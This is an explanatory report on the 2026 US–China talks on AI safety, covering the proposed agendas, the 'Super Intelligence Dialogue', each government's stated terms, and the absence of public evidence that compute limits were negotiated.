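Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Official talks on AI safety had by then been suspended for about two years. Reuters reported in July that they would resume. In early September, it reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks by AI systems and the alleged copying of American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, carried by the Korea Times, 2026). One source said Washington had also proposed that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information.

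The first US–China dialogue on AI took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A week earlier, The Korea Times' opinion piece *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) had warned against this arrangement, arguing that extreme risks should not become bargaining chips. Linking a compute agreement to trade could deter violations, since a country that broke the agreement might lose tariff reductions as well as chips. But a dispute over soybeans could also bring the agreement down. The present trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

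On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical-level talks but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

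Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline. The meeting produced two statements about AI beyond a general promise to cooperate, both made afterwards by the American side. Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ found no details about what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

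Trump's announcement changed his tone more than his policy. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, held the week of the announcement, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. On his return, he promised to keep pushing for new data centers at home and said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad. A president who accepted a compute agreement would have to persuade the same companies to build less.

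### Beijing's terms

In July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. In Shenzhen he repeated the point about human control and called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China wants international bodies to help write the rules and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

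The wording about national security is a complaint about export controls. The Korea Times reported that, before the talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that AI safety could become another way to contain Chinese technology. For Beijing, the commitment problem is that it might accept limits for the sake of safety and then find that Washington had kept or tightened its controls. The Commerce Department did little to reassure Beijing in November, when it issued its rule on renting chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

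None of these public terms rules out a limit on compute, but Xi has not said that China would accept one or what ratio it would accept.

### Whether compute limits have been on the table

There is no public evidence that the two governments have discussed a limit on chips, data centers or training runs. The reported agendas cover cyberattacks, distillation, model testing, incident alerts and human control of weapons. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said before the September summit that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Excluding export controls keeps the safety talks away from the most contentious dispute between the two countries, but it also prevents American officials in those talks from offering concessions on them, which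 supporters of an early agreement most want to trade.

Officials could have brought up compute limits privately, and the "joint guardrails" could turn out to include them. But McGuire suggests that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

The alerts that the governments chose instead are easier to sustain as power shifts. A warning about a runaway AI system is worth about as much to a strong China as to a weak one, so neither side gains by renegotiating later. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A compute agreement would need the same kind of domestic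 reporting for chips, and inspectors to check it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
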